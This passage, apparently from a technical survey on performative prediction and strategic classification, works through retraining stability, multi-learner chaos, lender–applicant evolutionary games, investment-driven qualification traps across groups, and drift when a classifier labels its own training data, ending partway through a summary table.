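Perdomo and colleagues' condition on retraining, εβ/γ < 1, limits how strongly people respond to a classifier but not the direction in which they move. When it fails, that direction determines whether an institution can still reach an equilibrium by retraining more cautiously.

### When slower retraining helps

In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, drivers leaving a concert jam the small country road that a navigation system predicted would be fastest. Let θ be the forecast traffic on a road and d the traffic that follows, and suppose that drivers avoid a road in proportion to its forecast:

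d = 1 − εθ.

Under squared error, the best new forecast is the last outcome, so full retraining gives θ(t+1) = 1 − εθ(t). The equilibrium is 1/(1 + ε), and each round multiplies the forecast's distance from it by −ε. At ε = 1.5 the equilibrium is 0.4, and a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625 and then 0.906, each time ending up 1.5 times as far from the equilibrium as before.

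Now let the institution move only a fraction a of the way to the new optimum, a technique known as damping:

θ(t+1) = (1 − a)θ(t) + a(1 − εθ(t)).

Collecting the terms in θ(t) gives a multiplier of 1 − a(1 + ε). Moving halfway (a = 0.5) at ε = 1.5 makes the multiplier −0.25, and the forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.375, 0.406 and 0.398, approaching 0.4. The forecast converges for any positive a below 2/(1 + ε), which is 0.8 here.

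If the outcome d rises with the prediction, as viewing does when a platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch, then d = 1 + εθ and the multiplier becomes 1 + a(ε − 1). When ε is above 1, the multiplier exceeds 1 for every positive a.

| Response at ε = 1.5 | Equilibrium | Full retraining | Half step | Tenth of a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the prediction | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
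| With the prediction | −2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

Smaller steps only slow the runaway. The distance from equilibrium more than doubles in 2 rounds with full retraining, and in 15 rounds with steps a tenth of that size. An institution that doesn't know which case it is in can look at its own refits. Smaller steps should help if the refits alternate around some value by growing amounts, but they won't if the refits keep moving in the same direction by growing amounts.

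The same rule covers classifiers with many parameters. If full retraining has an eigenvalue μ, damping changes it to 1 − a(1 − μ). A small enough a brings every damped eigenvalue below 1 in absolute value if and only if every μ has a real part below 1.

A slow population has the same effect as a cautious institution. If a fraction δ of drivers respond in each round and the rest repeat their last choice, full retraining gives the damped formula with δ in place of a. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 1.5 the multiplier is again −0.25. The bound m + rβ/γ from the previous section is 1.25 here, which is too large to guarantee convergence, because it adds the sizes of two influences that partly cancel.

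### What continuity guarantees

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument about an unbroken curve in a square to any number of parameters. A continuous map that sends a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The set must be bounded, because the map θ → 1 + θ moves every point on the real line. The theorem doesn't limit the number of fixed points or establish whether the map moves nearby points toward them or away.

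Bounding the two forecasts shows both gaps. Suppose the institution may only forecast values between −10 and 10, and picks the permitted value nearest to the last outcome. With d = 1 + 1.5θ, there are three equilibria, at −10, −2 and 10. Every start above −2 ends at 10, where the outcome is 16 and the forecast is wrong by 6 in every round. The bound creates this equilibrium by keeping the forecast from rising past 10. With d = 1 − 1.5θ and forecasts between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium is 0.4. If retraining starts from 0.5, the forecast swings more and more widely until it alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

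Finding an equilibrium by other means can also be hard. Farina and Perdomo (2026) report in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that Anagnostides and colleagues proved the search is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin. Search problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, by arguments like Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but no known method solves all of them quickly. This is a worst-case result, and some cases are easy, including the two forecasts above, which simple algebra solves.

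Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the institution draw its classifier at random from a collection. Their argument uses regret, the extra loss a learning method has built up compared with the best single classifier in hindsight. If a method's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, a uniform random choice among its T classifiers is close to an equilibrium, meaning that no single classifier would do better by more than regret/T on the data the collection produces. This needs no assumption about how people respond, so sudden jumps are allowed. Farina and Perdomo point out that these are common wherever an institution acts on a cutoff, as when a school gives extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a set level.

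In the example with no equilibrium, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the average of all outcomes so far, instead of only the latest one, gives the forecasts 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43. The forecasts approach 0.5 while the outcome keeps switching between 0 and 1, and no constant forecast would have done much better against those outcomes.

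A drawback of this solution is that two applicants with identical records may face different classifiers. It also does not always prevent runaway feedback. If the institution starts at 0 in the runaway example with forecasts bounded at 10, training on all past outcomes still carries it to 10, although Farina and Perdomo write that their result helps explain why common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops. At 10, the institution has no reason in hindsight to prefer another permitted forecast, even though the population has moved.

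### Several learners and one population

Suppose k navigation services forecast traffic on the same road, and drivers respond to all of them, so that d = 1 − ε(θ₁ + … + θₖ). If every service uses the last outcome as its next forecast, the multiplier is −kε. At ε = 0.4, a single service would converge, but three together have a multiplier of −1.2 and diverge, even if each service had found its own retraining safe when tested alone.

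Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, gave the general theory for such cases. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, use the following condition for simultaneous retraining:

(β₁ε₁/γ)² + … + (βₖεₖ/γ)² < 1.

Here εᵢ bounds how far learner i's data move when the combined list of everyone's parameters changes by one unit. Each learner's new classifier then moves by at most βᵢεᵢ/γ, and these movements add as squares because the distance is Euclidean. In the traffic example every εᵢ equals ε√k and β = γ, so the condition reduces to kε < 1, and the services stop converging exactly when kε reaches 1.

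An equilibrium of this kind requires each classifier to be the best one for the data that all the classifiers jointly produce. A Nash equilibrium extends the long-run optimal classifier to several learners. It requires that no learner could lower its loss by switching classifiers, taking into account how the switch would change its own data. As with a single learner, a system can be at either equilibrium without being at the other. Narang and colleagues can find Nash equilibria efficiently only when the game is monotone, a condition analogous to convexity for several loss functions.

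Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, showed that learners sharing a population can also behave chaotically. Each of their learners predicts the same outcome y from a list of features x, using weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The predictions push the outcome the other way:

y = (θ⁰ − λ₁θ₁ − … − λₖθₖ) · x + noise.

θ⁰ describes the outcome when nobody predicts it, and λᵢ is the influence of learner i. The sum of the influences, L, is the collective influence. In each round a learner multiplies every weight by exp(−η × slope), where the slope is that of its loss with respect to the weight, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η plays much the same part as a in the damped forecast. As long as no feature is a combination of the others, the system has exactly one equilibrium, which also gives the lowest total loss.

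Piliouras and Yu prove that, under some technical conditions, the learners converge to this equilibrium for any fixed influences if their learning rates are small enough. They also prove that when there are two features and all learners share a fixed learning rate, the system is chaotic once L is large enough, whatever that rate is. A rate that is low enough for the current learners can therefore become too high when more learners join.

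The transition is easiest to see when all learners start with the same weights. Let p be the weight on the first feature and p\* its equilibrium value. One round gives

p(t+1) = p / (p + (1 − p)exp(α(p − p\*))).

α is proportional to η(1 + L), and in the simulation by Piliouras and Yu it equals 20η(1 + L), with p\* at 0.7. The slope of the map at the equilibrium is 1 − αp\*(1 − p\*), or 1 − 0.21α, so the equilibrium is stable while α is below about 9.5. If η is 0.05 and each learner has an influence of 1, the equilibrium is stable with eight learners but loses stability when a ninth is added. The simulated weights were chaotic at L = 14, where α is 15.

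Chaos here means that there is an uncountable set of starting states from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close to each other but never stay close. At α = 15, starting weights of 0.200 and 0.201 both lead to 0.47 after five rounds of the map. After 19 rounds the weights are 0.30 and 0.56, and two rounds later they are 0.68 and 0.30. The rule contains no randomness, but forecasting the classifier far ahead would require knowing the starting weights with unattainable precision. Piliouras and Yu found that the loss also fluctuated irregularly.

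The long-run average of p still approaches 0.7. Each round subtracts α(p − 0.7) from the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and these subtractions must nearly cancel over time for the weights to stay away from 0 and 1. Starting from 0.2, the average of the first 21 values is already 0.69. An auditor who looked only at averages could conclude that the system had settled.

The theorem does not establish what share of starting states is affected, since an uncountable set can still be a negligible share of all states. In the simulation, the behaviour appeared from an ordinary start and persisted when the learners estimated their slopes from small samples, which suggests that it is not confined to rare cases. The sign of the response matters for applications. Piliouras and Yu motivate the model with hedge funds predicting prices, but funds that buy because they expect a rise push the price up. This is the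 reinforcing case, which Piliouras and Yu do not analyse.

### Where the starting point decides

When people move with the prediction, several equilibria can attract retraining. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2021), in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions*, study which one an institution reaches. In their simplest example the outcome is 1 with probability p(θ) and otherwise 0, and θ is the forecast. For θ between 0 and 1 they take

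p(θ) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − (θ − 1)²)),

which rises from 0 to 1. Retraining in very small steps under squared error follows dθ/dt = p(θ) − θ, so the forecast rises wherever p(θ) is above θ and falls wherever it is below. The two are equal at 0, at 1 and at about 0.23. A forecast that starts below 0.23 falls to 0, and one that starts above it climbs to 1.

Loss is zero at both endpoints, so the institution can't tell from its accuracy which one it is heading for, even though the endpoint determines whether the outcome happens to everyone or to no one. If the institution instead followed the slope of the long-run loss downward, the boundary between starting points that lead to 0 and those that lead to 1 would move to about 0.40. Starting from 0.3, for example, retraining leads to 1, while descending the long-run loss leads to 0.

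Dong and colleagues give a way to certify part of a basin without tracing every path. They start from the path an institution would take if it lowered the long-run loss directly, and treat the population response that retraining ignores as a disturbance of that path. Suppose the long-run loss within a distance r of a local minimum lies between c₁ and c₂ times the squared distance from the minimum. If the disturbance is also weak enough relative to the slope of the loss, retraining from any start within r√(c₁/c₂) of the minimum leads to a neighbourhood of it, or to the minimum itself if the disturbance vanishes there. The true basin may be much larger than this region.

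A second result drops the requirements on the curvature of the loss. Retraining that starts near an isolated local minimum still approaches it if the response that retraining ignores never pushes the classifier towards higher long-run loss. Dong and colleagues call this condition performative alignment. They acknowledge that the requirements of their main theorem are difficult to verify in practice. To draw the region, an institution has to know how people would respond to classifiers it hasn't deployed.

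### Lenders, applicants and the speed of retraining

*Collective dynamics of strategic classification* replaces the single institution with a population of lenders that adopt whatever has worked well for others. Lenders set either a Medium or a High bar. Good applicants, who would repay anyway, either apply as they are (Not adapt) or work to raise their score (Adapt). Bad applicants, who would currently default, either Fake a better record or truly Improve.

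Medium lenders accept all four kinds of applicant, including fakers. High lenders accept only good applicants who have adapted, so they reject bad applicants who have improved as well as fakers. An applicant gains 50 from being accepted, loses 5 by adapting or improving, and loses 1 by faking. A lender gains ρ if a loan is repaid and loses 50 if the borrower defaults.

Let x be the share of lenders that are Medium, y the share of good applicants who do not adapt, and z the share of bad applicants who fake. The replicator equations make a strategy spread when it earns more than the average in its population. With ρ = 20 and 85% good applicants, they are

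dx/dt = r x(1 − x)(3 + 17y − 10.5z)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(50x − 45)

dz/dt = 4z(1 − z).

The final bracket in each equation, or the 4 in the last one, is the advantage of one strategy over its alternative. A Medium lender earns 17y from good applicants whom a High lender would reject and 3 from bad applicants if all of them improve, but each one who fakes instead brings a loss of 50 rather than a gain of 20. Not adapting is the better strategy once more than 90% of lenders are Medium. Faking is always better than improving, because it costs 4 less and neither kind of lender treats the two differently. The number r is how fast lenders change their strategies relative to applicants.

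Two equilibria are stable. The labels give the strategy of lenders, good applicants and bad applicants, in that order.

| State | Meaning | Lender's gain per applicant | Good applicant's gain | Bad applicant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (H, A, F) | High bar, good adapt, bad fake | 17 | 45 | −1 |
| (M, NA, F) | Medium bar, good do not adapt, bad fake | 9.5 | 50 | 49 |

In (H, A, F) good applicants lose because they pay to prove a reliability they already had. Bad applicants pay for faking and are still rejected, partly because applying unchanged is not an option in the model. In (M, NA, F) the lenders lose because they accept every faker. No lender can avoid this loss on its own, because one that switched to a High bar would reject all the good applicants, none of whom has adapted, and earn nothing.

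The second equilibrium is stable only if the share of good applicants exceeds 50/(50 + ρ), which is 71% here. When half the applicants were good and ρ was 10, all 8,000 starting states tested ended at (H, A, F).

Raising r from 1 to 5 enlarged the basin of (M, NA, F) from 30% to 52% of starting states and shrank the other basin. Faster lenders ended more often in the state that is worse for them. The equilibria don't move, because r multiplies only the first equation and doesn't change where it equals zero. Their stability doesn't change either. When each population uses a single strategy, small deviations in the three shares grow or shrink independently, and r changes how fast one of them does so but not whether it grows or shrinks.

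The basins change because the outcome depends on how quickly lenders change relative to good applicants. Starting from x = 0.5, y = 0.8 and z = 0.5, the share of Medium lenders and the share of good applicants who adapt both rise at first. At r = 1, the Medium share peaks at about three quarters. By then so many good applicants have adapted that a High bar gives lenders a better payoff, and the system ends at (H, A, F). At r = 5, the Medium share passes 90% while about 70% of good applicants have still not adapted. Adapting then gives good applicants a lower payoff than not adapting, and the system ends at (M, NA, F).

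Zrnic and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied one decision-maker and a population of learning users, and found that faster updating by the decision-maker lowered the risk for both sides. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* suggests that competition among many lenders may explain the difference. Its equations also run in continuous time, so fast lenders can't overshoot as the traffic forecast did. A version with yearly retraining might behave differently.

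Two changes to the lenders' rules, both tested with half the applicants good and ρ = 10, alter the outcome more than speed does. If Medium lenders could detect every faker, 96% of starting states would lead to (M, NA, I), where lenders are moderate, good applicants pay nothing extra and bad applicants improve. Perfect detection is a strong assumption, so the paper also tests recourse, in which High lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify and accept those who truly improve.

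With recourse, most starting states lead to a mix of Medium and High lenders in which all good applicants adapt and all bad ones improve. The good applicants still bear an unnecessary burden. Starting states with many Medium lenders and many improvers lead to cycles instead. When nearly all lenders are Medium, faking becomes an easier way to get a loan than improving, so it spreads. Lenders then lose money and raise their bars, which makes improving worthwhile again. As applicants improve, lenders lower their bars because a High bar excludes good applicants who haven't adapted. The cycles circle a point with 92% Medium lenders and 20% fakers. When lenders adjust faster, more starting states lead to cycles, but the average over a cycle stays the same.

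## Populations that invest in qualifications or game the classifier

In the baseline version of the lending game in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, every bad applicant ended up faking because faking cost less than improving. Many other models assume a formula for how the population changes without specifying how people decide. There are at least three accounts of that decision: people may weigh the cost of qualifying against the reward, copy neighbours who did well, or change their features just enough to pass. Their predictions differ on whether a group that starts behind will catch up, and on whether a rising acceptance rate means that more people are qualified.

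### Investing when it pays

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) models people who decide whether to become qualified before an institution assesses them, as a student might choose harder courses before applying to college. Each round has a new cohort. Becoming qualified requires an investment C, which varies from person to person. Each person's features, such as test scores, then depend on their group and on whether they are qualified. The institution sees only the features, and anyone it accepts gains w, qualified or not.

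Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the fraction of qualified people whom the classifier θ accepts, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the fraction of unqualified people whom it accepts. Someone who invests can expect w·TPR − C, and someone who doesn't can expect w·FPR. Investing pays when

w(TPR − FPR) > C.

A classifier that accepts everyone gives people no reason to invest, and neither does one that accepts nobody.

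Let G(x) be the fraction of a group whose cost is below x. (G stood for the retraining rule in earlier sections.) The group's qualification rate is then

q = G(w(TPR − FPR)).

The institution gains p from each qualified person it accepts and loses c on each unqualified one. If group a has share nₐ and qualification rate qₐ, the institution picks the classifier that maximises the sum over all groups of

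nₐ[p·TPRₐ·qₐ − c·FPRₐ·(1 − qₐ)].

The next cohort responds to this classifier, and the institution retrains. Write J(q) for the value of TPR − FPR under the classifier that the institution picks when the rate is q. For a single group the whole loop is

q(t+1) = G(wJ(q(t))).

### A test with two grades

Suppose that w = 0.6, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that G(x) = x, and that p = c = 1. The only feature is a test that 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people pass. Accepting those who pass is profitable if 0.8q > 0.2(1 − q), or q > 0.2. Accepting those who fail as well is profitable only if q > 0.8.

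| Current rate q | Whom the institution accepts | TPR − FPR | Next rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | those who pass | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Above 0.8 | everyone | 0 | 0 |

Both 0% and 36% are stable equilibria. At 0%, nobody invests because the institution accepts nobody, and it accepts nobody because anyone who passes the test must be unqualified and lucky. A group that starts at 19% falls to 0% in the next round. So does a group that starts at 81%, because the institution ignores the test and the next cohort has no reason to invest.

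If no one in a group invests, lowering the cost of investing can't get them to start, because investing has no benefit and any positive cost outweighs it. But if the institution accepted those who pass for a single round, 36% of the next cohort would invest, and accepting those who pass would then be in the institution's own interest.

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) found this mechanism in a model of hiring. If an employer judges two identical groups separately, the qualified share can settle at 0.36 in one group and 0 in the other. The employer is then right to believe that the second group is less qualified, but only because of how the employer treats that group.

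When the score is finer than pass or fail, the equilibria are the points where the curve G(wJ(q)) meets the diagonal. The curve is zero when q is low, because the institution then accepts nobody, and zero again at q = 1, because it then accepts everyone. If the curve rises above the diagonal anywhere in between, it must cross it at least twice, so there are at least two non-zero equilibria. Liu and colleagues extend this result of Coate and Loury from a single score to any number of features, assuming that J varies continuously and that no feature value occurs only among the qualified.

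If the curve crosses the diagonal exactly twice, the lower equilibrium is unstable because the curve is steeper than the diagonal there. The upper equilibrium is stable unless the curve falls so steeply there that the rate overshoots by growing amounts.

A perfect test removes the trap. The test accepts every qualified person and nobody else (TPR = 1, FPR = 0), so the institution uses it at any qualification rate above zero. Then J = TPR − FPR = 1, and the next rate is G(w), or 0.6 with these numbers. This is the only non-zero equilibrium and the highest rate any classifier can produce, since J can't exceed 1.

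A nearly perfect test is almost as good as a perfect one. Liu and colleagues prove a bound for a single group with p = c = 1. With w = 0.6 and costs spread evenly, the bound implies that if some classifier has both error rates at or below 1%, any group that starts with 10% to 90% of its members qualified will have at least 54% qualified from the next round on. The proof shows that a group that starts in the 10% to 90% range stays in it. An institution can measure error rates on its current data, so here a one-step check supports a long-run guarantee, provided people invest as the model assumes.

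### One threshold for two groups

A classifier that is perfect for one group may misclassify members of another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, scores run from 0 to 1. Qualified members of group 1 score above 0.4 and unqualified members score below it, while in group 2 the cutoff is 0.8. Within each group, the scores of qualified and unqualified members are each spread evenly over their range. As before, w = 0.6 and G(x) = x. Suppose that the groups are equally large, that p = c = 1, and that the institution must use one threshold for everyone.

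The scores between 0.4 and 0.8 belong to qualified members of group 1 and unqualified members of group 2. Group 1's qualified members spread over a range of length 0.6 and group 2's unqualified members over a range of length 0.8, so a lower threshold pays if

q₁/0.6 > (1 − q₂)/0.8.

If this holds, the institution lowers the threshold all the way to 0.4. If the reverse holds, it raises it to 0.8.

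With a threshold of 0.4, the institution classifies group 1 perfectly, and 60% of that group invests. It also accepts half of group 2's unqualified members, so TPR − FPR is 0.5 for group 2 and only 30% invest. The left side of the condition is 1 and the right side is 0.875, so the institution keeps the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it accepts only a third of group 1's qualified members, so 20% of group 1 and 60% of group 2 invest. The two sides are 0.33 and 0.5, and the institution again has no reason to change the threshold.

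| Threshold | q₁ | q₂ | Both groups | Profit per applicant | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.275 | yes |
| 0.57 | 43% | 43% | 43% | 0.286 | no |
| 0.8 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.333 | yes |
| 0.4 for group 1, 0.8 for group 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.600 | yes |

The equal outcome at 0.57 is an equilibrium, but even a slight disturbance moves the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8. Fewer people are qualified at 0.8 than at 0.4, but the institution earns more.

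Which of the two thresholds the institution settles on depends on how many people are qualified at first, and a higher initial rate can lead to a lower final one. The institution chooses the lower threshold when 4q₁ + 3q₂ > 3, where q₁ and q₂ are the fractions of groups 1 and 2 that are qualified. If 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 are qualified at first, the threshold goes to 0.8 and 60% of group 2 end up qualified. If 40% of group 2 are qualified at first instead, the threshold goes to 0.4 and 30% of group 2 end up qualified. With more qualified members at first, fewer unqualified people have scores between 0.4 and 0.8, so the institution can lower the threshold without accepting too many of them.

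Both equilibria exist only when the reward w is between about 0.55 and 0.69. With a smaller reward, only the high-threshold equilibrium exists, and with a larger one, only the low-threshold equilibrium does.

Microsoft Research illustrates the same process with SAT scores. In one group, qualified students score above 1200, and in the other above 1500. A college that starts with a threshold of 1400 discourages the first group from investing. It then finds fewer qualified applicants below 1500 and raises its threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

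This can happen even when neither group has lower scores. Liu and colleagues also consider two groups that are mirror images of each other but whose best classifiers put different weights on several features. If the gain p exceeds the loss c, the institution chooses the weights that suit the group in which more people are qualified, and that group keeps its lead. If c exceeds p, the institution chooses the weights that suit the other group, which then invests more and overtakes the first. The institution then switches weights, and the cycle repeats. When the two sets of weights are 45 degrees apart and w and G are as before, the groups' qualification rates swap between 60% and 30% every round.

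### Separate rules and subsidies

In the threshold example, setting a separate threshold for each group brings both groups to 60%. Liu and colleagues prove that if a perfect classifier exists for each group, using separate classifiers never lowers any group's equilibrium rate. Using separate classifiers requires the institution to know each applicant's group and be allowed to use that information.

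When features are imperfect, using a separate rule for each group can trap the group that starts behind at a low qualification rate. Suppose an institution gives the two-grade test to two groups of equal size, with qualification rates of 50% and 10%. If it applies one rule to everyone, it accepts those who pass, because the combined rate is 30%, and both groups move to 36%. If it sets a separate rule for each group, it accepts no one from the second group, whose rate is below 20%, and that rate falls to zero.

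Liu and colleagues ran a simulation in 2019 to see how large such effects might be, using statistics on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They fitted curves to the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted in each of four racial groups. They assumed that anyone who invests, at cost C, becomes able to repay and draws a score from the repayers' curve. The two curves overlap heavily in every group, so no classifier is close to perfect.

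When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the equilibrium rates of the White and Asian groups and lowered those of the Black and Hispanic groups, each by less than three percentage points. The effects were much larger in runs with only the Asian and Hispanic groups, for which Liu and colleagues chose costs that produced several stable equilibria. If the starting rate was too low or too high, one of the groups ended with far fewer qualified members under separate rules than under a common one.

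Subsidies that make investment cheaper are more reliable, but they can also be too large. In the two-grade test, halving everyone's cost raises the positive equilibrium from 36% to 72%. Cutting costs by 60% would raise the rate to 90%, and the institution would then accept everyone. The next cohort wouldn't invest, and after that the institution would accept nobody. A milder reversal occurred in the simulation, where lowering the Black group's average cost raised its equilibrium rate until the average cost fell below 0.35, and then the rate dropped. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, the rate cycled. Large subsidies for one group also lowered other groups' rates.

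The effect of a subsidy also depends on what it pays for. Microsoft Research contrasts subsidizing tuition at a good high school, which changes whether a student is qualified, with subsidizing SAT preparation, which may raise only the score. It cites earlier work in which the second kind of subsidy could harm the group it was meant to help.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading their simulation as policy advice. A capable business owner can default after a shock that no investment would have prevented, and a real lender can observe repayment only among the people it lends to.

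Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, tested in the laboratory whether people invest as the model predicts. In their setting, theory allows either a benign equilibrium, where the stereotype disappears, or a patronising one, where it persists. Participants easily reached the benign equilibrium. Where theory predicted the patronising one, they invested more than predicted and moved away from it. Carlin and colleagues attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to sure outcomes. If people outside the laboratory also over-invest, the model overstates how durable low-investment traps are.

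### Copying neighbours

People deciding whether to qualify for a loan may not know any error rates, but they can see how their friends fared. Raab and Liu (2021), in *Unintended Selection*, model people who copy successful members of their own group. In the model, scores depend on qualification in the same way for every group, and a bank applies one threshold to all applicants. The groups differ only in size and in their starting qualification rates.

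Let S₁ be the average success of qualified people and S₀ that of unqualified people. Both averages include people who get a loan and people who don't, so they depend on the threshold. Because all groups face the same threshold and have the same score distributions, S₁ and S₀ are the same in every group.

Suppose that in each round everyone picks a member of their own group to copy, with a probability proportional to that person's success. Qualified people make up a fraction q of the group and have weight S₁ each, and the rest have weight S₀ each. The fraction who copy a qualified person is therefore

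q(t+1) = qS₁ / (qS₁ + (1 − q)S₀).

This is the replicator equation in discrete time. Its consequence for groups is easiest to see in terms of odds, the ratio of qualified to unqualified people:

q(t+1)/(1 − q(t+1)) = (S₁/S₀) × q(t)/(1 − q(t)).

Each round multiplies every group's odds of being qualified by the same number, S₁/S₀, so the ratio between two groups' odds never changes. If 60% of one group and 20% of another are qualified, their odds are 1.5 and 0.25, and the first group's odds will stay six times the second's.

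The overall qualification rate does change, and it settles at about 43%, where qualified and unqualified people are equally successful on average (S₁ = S₀). In the payoffs that Raab and Liu simulate, unqualified people who get loans have the highest success, 5.5 against 1 for qualified borrowers. The bank lowers its threshold when more applicants are qualified, so when the overall rate is high, it gives loans to more unqualified people, and others start to copy them. When the rate is low, the reverse happens. Two groups of equal size that start at 60% and 20% end near 63% and 22%, so the gap between them grows slightly.

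Any pair of rates with this overall average is an equilibrium, so for two groups the equilibria form a line. After a small disturbance the system returns to the line, but generally to a different point, so no single equilibrium is stable. Nothing in the dynamics equalizes the two groups' rates. The bank's error rates are the same for both groups throughout, so a regulator who checked only error rates would not notice a gap between the groups.

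Groups of rational investors in the same situation would have equal qualification rates after one round. Identical groups under one classifier face the same costs and the same w(TPR − FPR), and their earlier rates don't affect their decisions. The gap persists in Raab and Liu's model because people in a less qualified group have fewer qualified people to copy.

In their simulation, separate thresholds close the gap because each group moves to 43% qualified on its own. This depends on the payoffs: among people the bank rejects, the qualified have a success of 0.5 and the unqualified 0.1, so qualification spreads even in a group that gets no loans. If rejected qualified people did worse, the qualification rate of a group that started low enough and was judged alone would fall towards zero, as in the two-grade test. Raab and Liu also propose a feedback controller that adjusts each group's threshold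 until the gap closes.

They consider strict isolation between groups their most doubtful assumption and conjecture that even weak contact would remove the gap. A rough calculation supports them. Near equilibrium S₁ equals S₀, so people copy at random. If two groups were the same size and 1% of the people each group copied came from the other, the gap would shrink by 2% a round and halve in about 34 rounds, which is still a generation if each round takes a year.

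### When the model labels its own training data

The institutions in both models know how many people are truly qualified. Finding that out can be slow and expensive, and some institutions let their classifier label new cases. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when people adapt to that classifier.

Each round brings new applicants from the same population. They know the previous classifier, and each changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort of reaching the accepted region. The institution then adds two batches to its training data. One contains N applicants from the last round, labelled with the model's own decisions. The other contains K people from the general population who have not changed their features, labelled by human experts. N is usually much larger than K.

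Xie and Zhang illustrate one round with ten people. The training set starts with four, two of them labeled "qualified". Four applicants then adapt to the classifier. Three of them are truly qualified, but the model accepts all four and labels them "qualified". Experts add two more people, one qualified and one unqualified. The share of positive labels in the training set has risen from 50% to 70%, and a classifier fitted to these data will be more lenient.

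The acceptance rate rises in every round if the model can fit its training labels exactly and a higher value of any feature makes qualification more likely. If K/N is below some threshold, the institution eventually accepts everyone. Xie and Zhang have no formula for the threshold and note that it could be very small, but in their experiments the acceptance rate rose towards 100% at K/N = 0.05.

The true qualification rate behaves differently. It jumps when people first respond to the classifier, because Xie and Zhang assume that changes in features are real. Someone who raises a score to x becomes as likely to be qualified as anyone else with that score. After that, the rate never rises, and usually falls, if two conditions hold in the region that the first classifier rejects: the density of people does not decrease towards higher features, and the chance of being qualified climbs at least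 as fast at high values as at low ones. Formally, both the cumulative distribution of features and the chance of qualification are convex there. Under these conditions, as the classifier becomes more lenient, fewer people have a reason to improve, and each improves by less.

A small calculation shows the two rates diverging. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a person with score x is qualified with probability x², and everyone can raise their score by up to 0.3. People less than 0.3 below the threshold move up to it, and the rest stay where they are. The last column shows what happens if the change is only cosmetic.

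| Threshold | Acceptance rate | Qualification rate, real changes | Qualification rate, cosmetic changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60% | 38.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 36.9% | 33.3% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 100% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The institution's data would look the same whether applicants are improving or faking. The training set never includes the true label of an adapted applicant, so the acceptance rate follows the same path in both cases.

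Bias in the experts' labels can widen the gap between the acceptance rate and the qualification rate or narrow it for a while. Under the same conditions, the gap grows in every round from the first retraining on if the experts label accurately or too generously. If they underestimate people, their bias partly offsets the drift and the gap shrinks, although it may grow again later.

Xie and Zhang simulated applicants over 15 rounds on four data sets: two artificial, one generated from German credit records, and one fitted to real credit-card applications. They used 5 human labels for every 100 model labels. In all four, acceptance rose and qualification fell after an initial jump, although only one of the artificial sets met all the theorems' conditions. The credit-card data showed this pattern only approximately. The simulated applicants respond as the theory assumes, so the experiments test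 how much the mathematical conditions matter, not whether real applicants behave this way.

Their remedy is to randomise the labels. If the model estimates that an applicant has a 60% chance of being qualified, the institution labels that applicant "qualified" with probability 0.6 instead of always. The training labels then keep following the experts' judgement on average, and the drift stops. Any bias in the experts' judgement remains. The remedy also requires applicants to really improve. If they merely fake a score, the model's estimate for that score is too high, and random labelling doesn't correct it.

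### Improvement and gaming

Classical strategic classification treats every change of features as gaming that leaves the true label unchanged. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption. Like Xie and Zhang, it assumes that the relationship between features and the probability of being qualified stays the same when people change their features. What counts as manipulation depends on the deployed classifier, and the paper doesn't divide features in advance into causes and mere correlates of qualification.

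That is convenient for theory, but it excludes outright faking, which worries lenders most. According to *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), earlier work found that an institution can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is easier than every way of gaming.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) argues that the design of the classifiers alone can encourage long-run improvement when people face a series of them, with promotion to a higher level for those who pass and relegation for those who fail. Someone who will face many tests may have a reason to improve that a one-time applicant lacks, since a real skill can help again at the next test. The paper also compares the results, over an unlimited number of rounds, for a person who never games and one who never improves. In its simulations, never gaming did better than random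 mixtures of the available actions.

### Which assumption leads to which outcome

The table shows what each assumption about people implies for the long run. The rows on model-generated labels apply when the institution has few human labels.

| What people do | Long-run qualification rate | Long-run acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Invest when it pays, with a perfect classifier for each group | G(w) in each group, from any start above zero | exactly the qualified |
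| Invest when it pays, with imperfect features | zero, a positive rate or a cycle, depending on costs and the starting rate | nobody in the trap at zero, otherwise a mix of qualified and unqualified people |
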